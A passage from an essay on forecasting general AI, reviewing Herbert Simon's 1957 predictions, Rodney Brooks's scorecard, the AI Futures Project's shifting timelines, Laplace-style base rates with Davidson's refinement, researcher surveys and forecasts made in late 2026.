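If a language model passed the 1911 test without hints or leaked information, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view that language models can't make such leaps. Passing wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI by Hassabis's definition, because it could derive general relativity and still be unable to learn an office job over several months. Nor would failing show that a system lacks general intelligence, since almost every human would fail.

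A pass would bear more directly on superintelligence, because it would mean that AI could make at least some of the conceptual advances that only exceptional people have made so far. A company could then run thousands of copies of the system on the problems holding back AI research. But the proportionality thesis could still be false. Even if a machine matched Einstein, its successor might be 10% better or hardly better at all. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI improved the next, using the same people and the same amount of computation each time.

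## What past forecasts and base rates show

Nobody has yet measured how much each generation of AI improves the next, so any predicted date for general AI depends heavily on judgement. People have been publishing such predictions for almost seventy years, long enough to check many of them.

### Simon's four predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that the world now had machines "that think, that learn and that create". He made four predictions for the next ten years. Dreyfus quoted them in 1965, with two years left.

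| Simon's prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | 1997, when Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996, if proving a conjecture that people had posed is enough (William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture); otherwise 2026, with the exponent of matrix multiplication |
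| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach, but critics disagreed about its worth |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet; such models are common, but most theories are still in words |

According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon acknowledged that he was out by a factor of four on chess. The fourth prediction annoyed psychologists at the time, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that mathematicians criticised the speech too. But in an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

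He had extrapolated from what computers could already do. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his examples, which included a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played a fair game of checkers and one that composed music a "competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. Given that progress, ten years must have seemed long enough. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in geometry, was even more optimistic. In 1960 he said that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In 1965 Dreyfus reported that machines were still not proving such theorems.

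Simon also forecast general intelligence, claiming that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Of the five forecasts, only this one has no date. The dated forecasts are little help in judging it, because Deep Blue became the best chess player in the world without being able to do anything else.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some he added a year by which it would. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic. In August he settled seven more ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. The table gives the main predictions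 on cars, robots and AI.

| | Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's scoring in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right: Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| | Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars remotely |
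| | Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | Not before 2027 | Right, but far too optimistic: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Robots | Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| | Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, and much further away than that |
| | Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
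| AI | A "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| | Conversational agent that keeps long-term context | Demonstrated from 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, because language models have no lasting memory |
| | AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |

Brooks's record on cars and robots is very good, especially compared with that of industry executives. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by the end of 2025, and none has. His own prediction about taxis that stop anywhere is the doubtful case, because a passenger in San Francisco can already take a ride with nobody in the driver's seat, eight years before the date he gave. He doesn't count these rides because the cars still sometimes need help from staff,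 which is a serious objection. When the power failed across much of the city in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the requests piled up and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

The form of the predictions also helps him. "Not before 2028" can be wrong only if progress is fast, and anyone who had written "not before 2100" for every item would have a perfect score so far. The few predictions that also give a latest date are a harder test.

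The scorecard is less impressive on language models. Brooks admits he had no idea in 2018 that they would be the next big thing. It is also hard to call them something beyond deep learning, since he himself explains that they are built from many-layered neural networks. The larger problem is that none of his dated predictions was about writing software or proving theorems, the two areas in which AI has since improved most. His score therefore doesn't reflect his biggest misjudgement of 2018, which was about how far machines were from understanding a short program.

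Brooks was surprised by how quickly SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The total rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year. His pessimism rests largely on how slowly people deploy complicated technology, but SpaceX deployed the Falcon 9 very quickly once it worked.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Among forecasters on the other side, the AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has documented its views most fully. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

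*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, but many readers took it as the expected date. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and many years in the 2030s and 2040s a little each. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will probably come later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would be slower.

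In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By mid-2025, AI scored 74.5% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% of that predicted. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included.

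The scenario has AI taking over programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21/0.65, or 32 months, so AI would take over programming in December 2027 and reach superintelligence in the middle of 2029. At 75%, the dates are August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume that all parts of the scenario slow down equally, but they haven't slowed equally. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's boost to research, on which the whole scenario depends, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the forecasters replied that the companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

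The AI Futures Project's expected dates for AGI have moved a great deal. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history up to January 2026. The project uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher standard than most.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
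| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The later dates forecast in 2025 came partly from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the project now expected less help from AI along the way. Some newspapers then compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported a much larger delay. The error was still appearing in October, when Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's new median as 2034, more than three years later than the median Kokotajlo had published.

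The forecasts had started moving the other way in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had expected. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating programming from three years to one. In November, after METR estimated that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward much further. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give AGI, by their demanding definition, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows down.

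### What the changes reveal about the method

A changed forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, because good forecasters change their minds as more evidence arrives. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If they are confident that next month's forecast will give an earlier date for general AI, they should move to an earlier date now.

The project's model forecast November poorly, which counts against it. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would by then be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was overconfident. The forecasters investigated but reached no firm conclusion.

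A simplified version that Lifland and colleagues published in August shows how sensitive such models can be. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and defines the gain as the speed-up minus 1, so programmers who work twice as fast with AI have a gain of 1. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain doubles every five months, and that AI could replace programmers completely once the speed-up reached about 20, a gain of 19. Starting from a gain of 1, reaching 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the date at May 2028.

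The forecast date depends on today's speed-up, which nobody knows. Anthropic's staff thought it was about fourfold, which gives a date of autumn 2027, while METR's lowest measurement was 1.04, which gives spring 2030. The forecasters had good reasons for choosing a number in between, but the formula will keep producing large revisions because disagreement about the present speed-up can move the date by two and a half years.

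Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November revisions but thought people should have made many of them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace all along. He also thought some forecasters were now overreacting, and put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Laplace's rule

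A base rate is a way to get a forecast without judging the technology at all. The simplest method comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that general AI has the same chance p of arriving in any year, and that we know nothing about p, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n years without success is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m such years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more years will pass without success after n already have. The chance of success in those m years is therefore

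m / (n + m + 1)

The field of artificial intelligence got its name in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt to build general AI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81 chance, or about 12%, of success in the next ten years.

| Starting point | Years without success | Chance in the next ten years | Chance reaches 50% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field 2,000 years old, roughly like chemistry | 2,000 | 0.5% | 4027 |
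| 1956, the founding of AI | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 | 40% | 2041 |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting point, which the rule does not determine. People who think the work of the 1960s was a dead end have a reason to start in 2012, while those who think AI still lacks its basic theory could say that we haven't reached the starting point yet.

Laplace's rule does usefully predict that forecasters will move their dates later as time passes. After n years without success, the rule puts the 50% date n + 1 years away, so each further year without success makes that date two years later. Some of Kokotajlo's move to later dates in 2025 probably came from the passing of time alone, without any bad news about AI.

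### Counting research instead of years

Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to the start of AI research. In 1956, with n at zero, it would have given general AI a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of arriving within ten years. The estimate is so high because the rule assumes that every value of p is equally likely, which implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. Hardly any ambitious research goal has odds that good.

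Tom Davidson, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, published a better version in 2021. He set the chance for the first year separately, using the record of other ambitious goals in science and technology, and settled on about 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, the formula becomes

m / (n + m + N − 1)

which is Laplace's rule when N is 2. With N at 300, the chance in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%.

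Davidson also questioned whether years are the right thing to count. A year in which 100,000 people work on AI should bring more progress than one in which 50 do. He therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of research done so far as one attempt. If that total has grown by 11% a year since 1956, researchers have made about 730 attempts and will make another 105 in the next ten years. A typical field grows more slowly, by about four such attempts a year, so a first-year chance of 1 in 300 becomes roughly 1 in 1,300 per attempt. The chance of success in ten years is then

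105 / (730 + 105 + 1,299) ≈ 5%

or about twice the figure for calendar years. If AI systems start doing much of the research and the total grows by 40% a year instead, the next decade contains about 340 attempts and the chance rises to 14%. This makes the method more sensible than a count of years, but it also means that the result depends on how much research AI will do, which is one of the things people disagree about.

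Davidson also tried counting computation, and combined his methods into a chance of about 8% that general AI would arrive by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignored what AI could already do, so his figures are a starting point for someone who then looks at that evidence. They also predate ChatGPT.

### What researchers say in surveys

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and Voss reports that 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

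The question wasn't about when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result as evidence that it is far away. A researcher who expects somebody to invent the missing piece next year would also answer "unlikely". The result shows that most respondents rejected the strongest version of the steady-progress view, in which developers only have to enlarge their current systems. Even this is a little uncertain, because the first reasoning models were only six months old at the time, and some respondents but not others may have counted them as a current approach.

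A larger survey, run in late 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, did ask about dates. It questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and the corresponding date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The 69-year gap means that the answers depended heavily on the wording and that the researchers had not already worked out a date. The forecast for tasks had also moved 13 years closer, from 2060 in the same survey a year earlier.

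### Forecasts made in late 2026

Well-known people have a poor record of predicting the year AI will reach a milestone. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions and judged one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site chooses the most publicized predictions, so this isn't a fair sample, and some of the incorrect predictions were only late. For example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and at many companies it now writes nearly all of it.

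Elon Musk's forecasts have been less useful. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human "around the end of next year". In August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of the following year. The predicted date had moved from 2025 to 2027 and was still about a year and a half away.

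Marcus has usually done better, though his task is easier. At the end of 2025 he counted 16 of his 17 most confident predictions for that year as correct, including that AGI would not arrive. He deserves little credit for that one, because Laplace's rule, starting from 1956, would have given AGI less than a 2% chance of arriving in 2025. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree, but by November 2026 many did.

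Forecasters give dates for different kinds of advanced AI. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

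| Forecaster | Forecast | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% before 2028 | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do |
| Hassabis | Two to three years from October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% before 2028 | An AI at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Sentinel | About 2028 | Superhuman AI |
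| Marcus | Not in 2026 or 2027 | AGI, for which he has proposed ten sample tasks |

Legg has set the easiest target, even though his forecast looks the boldest. Any machine that matched the top experts at virtually everything could also do what people typically do, so Lifland and his colleagues must think Legg's kind of AGI is at least as likely before 2028 as their own. In 2011 Legg wrote that his average estimate for the arrival of human-level AGI was 2028, and he has stayed close to that date while others have moved theirs by decades.

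Marcus's ten tasks range from things ordinary people do to writing a Pulitzer-worthy book. On 2 September he thought AI had solved approximately none of them, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. Two of the tasks are to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 and the autumn's computer-checked proofs come much closer to achieving these two than anything Marcus had seen when he wrote, although ARC Prize's games are far simpler than commercial ones.

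Laplace's rule, applied from 1956, gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in the next year, or odds of 1 to 71. To go from that base rate to a 65% chance, or odds of about 1.86 to 1, Legg would have to think the recent evidence is about 130 times as likely if AGI is a year away as if it isn't. If he started from 2012, he would need a factor of only 28.

Three pieces of evidence that each favour early AGI by a factor of five combine to a factor of 125 only if they are independent. The usual pieces, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and reports from the companies' own staff, are not independent, because they all describe the same few models. If those models are good at the work that people measure and poor at the rest, all three will overstate the models' general ability.
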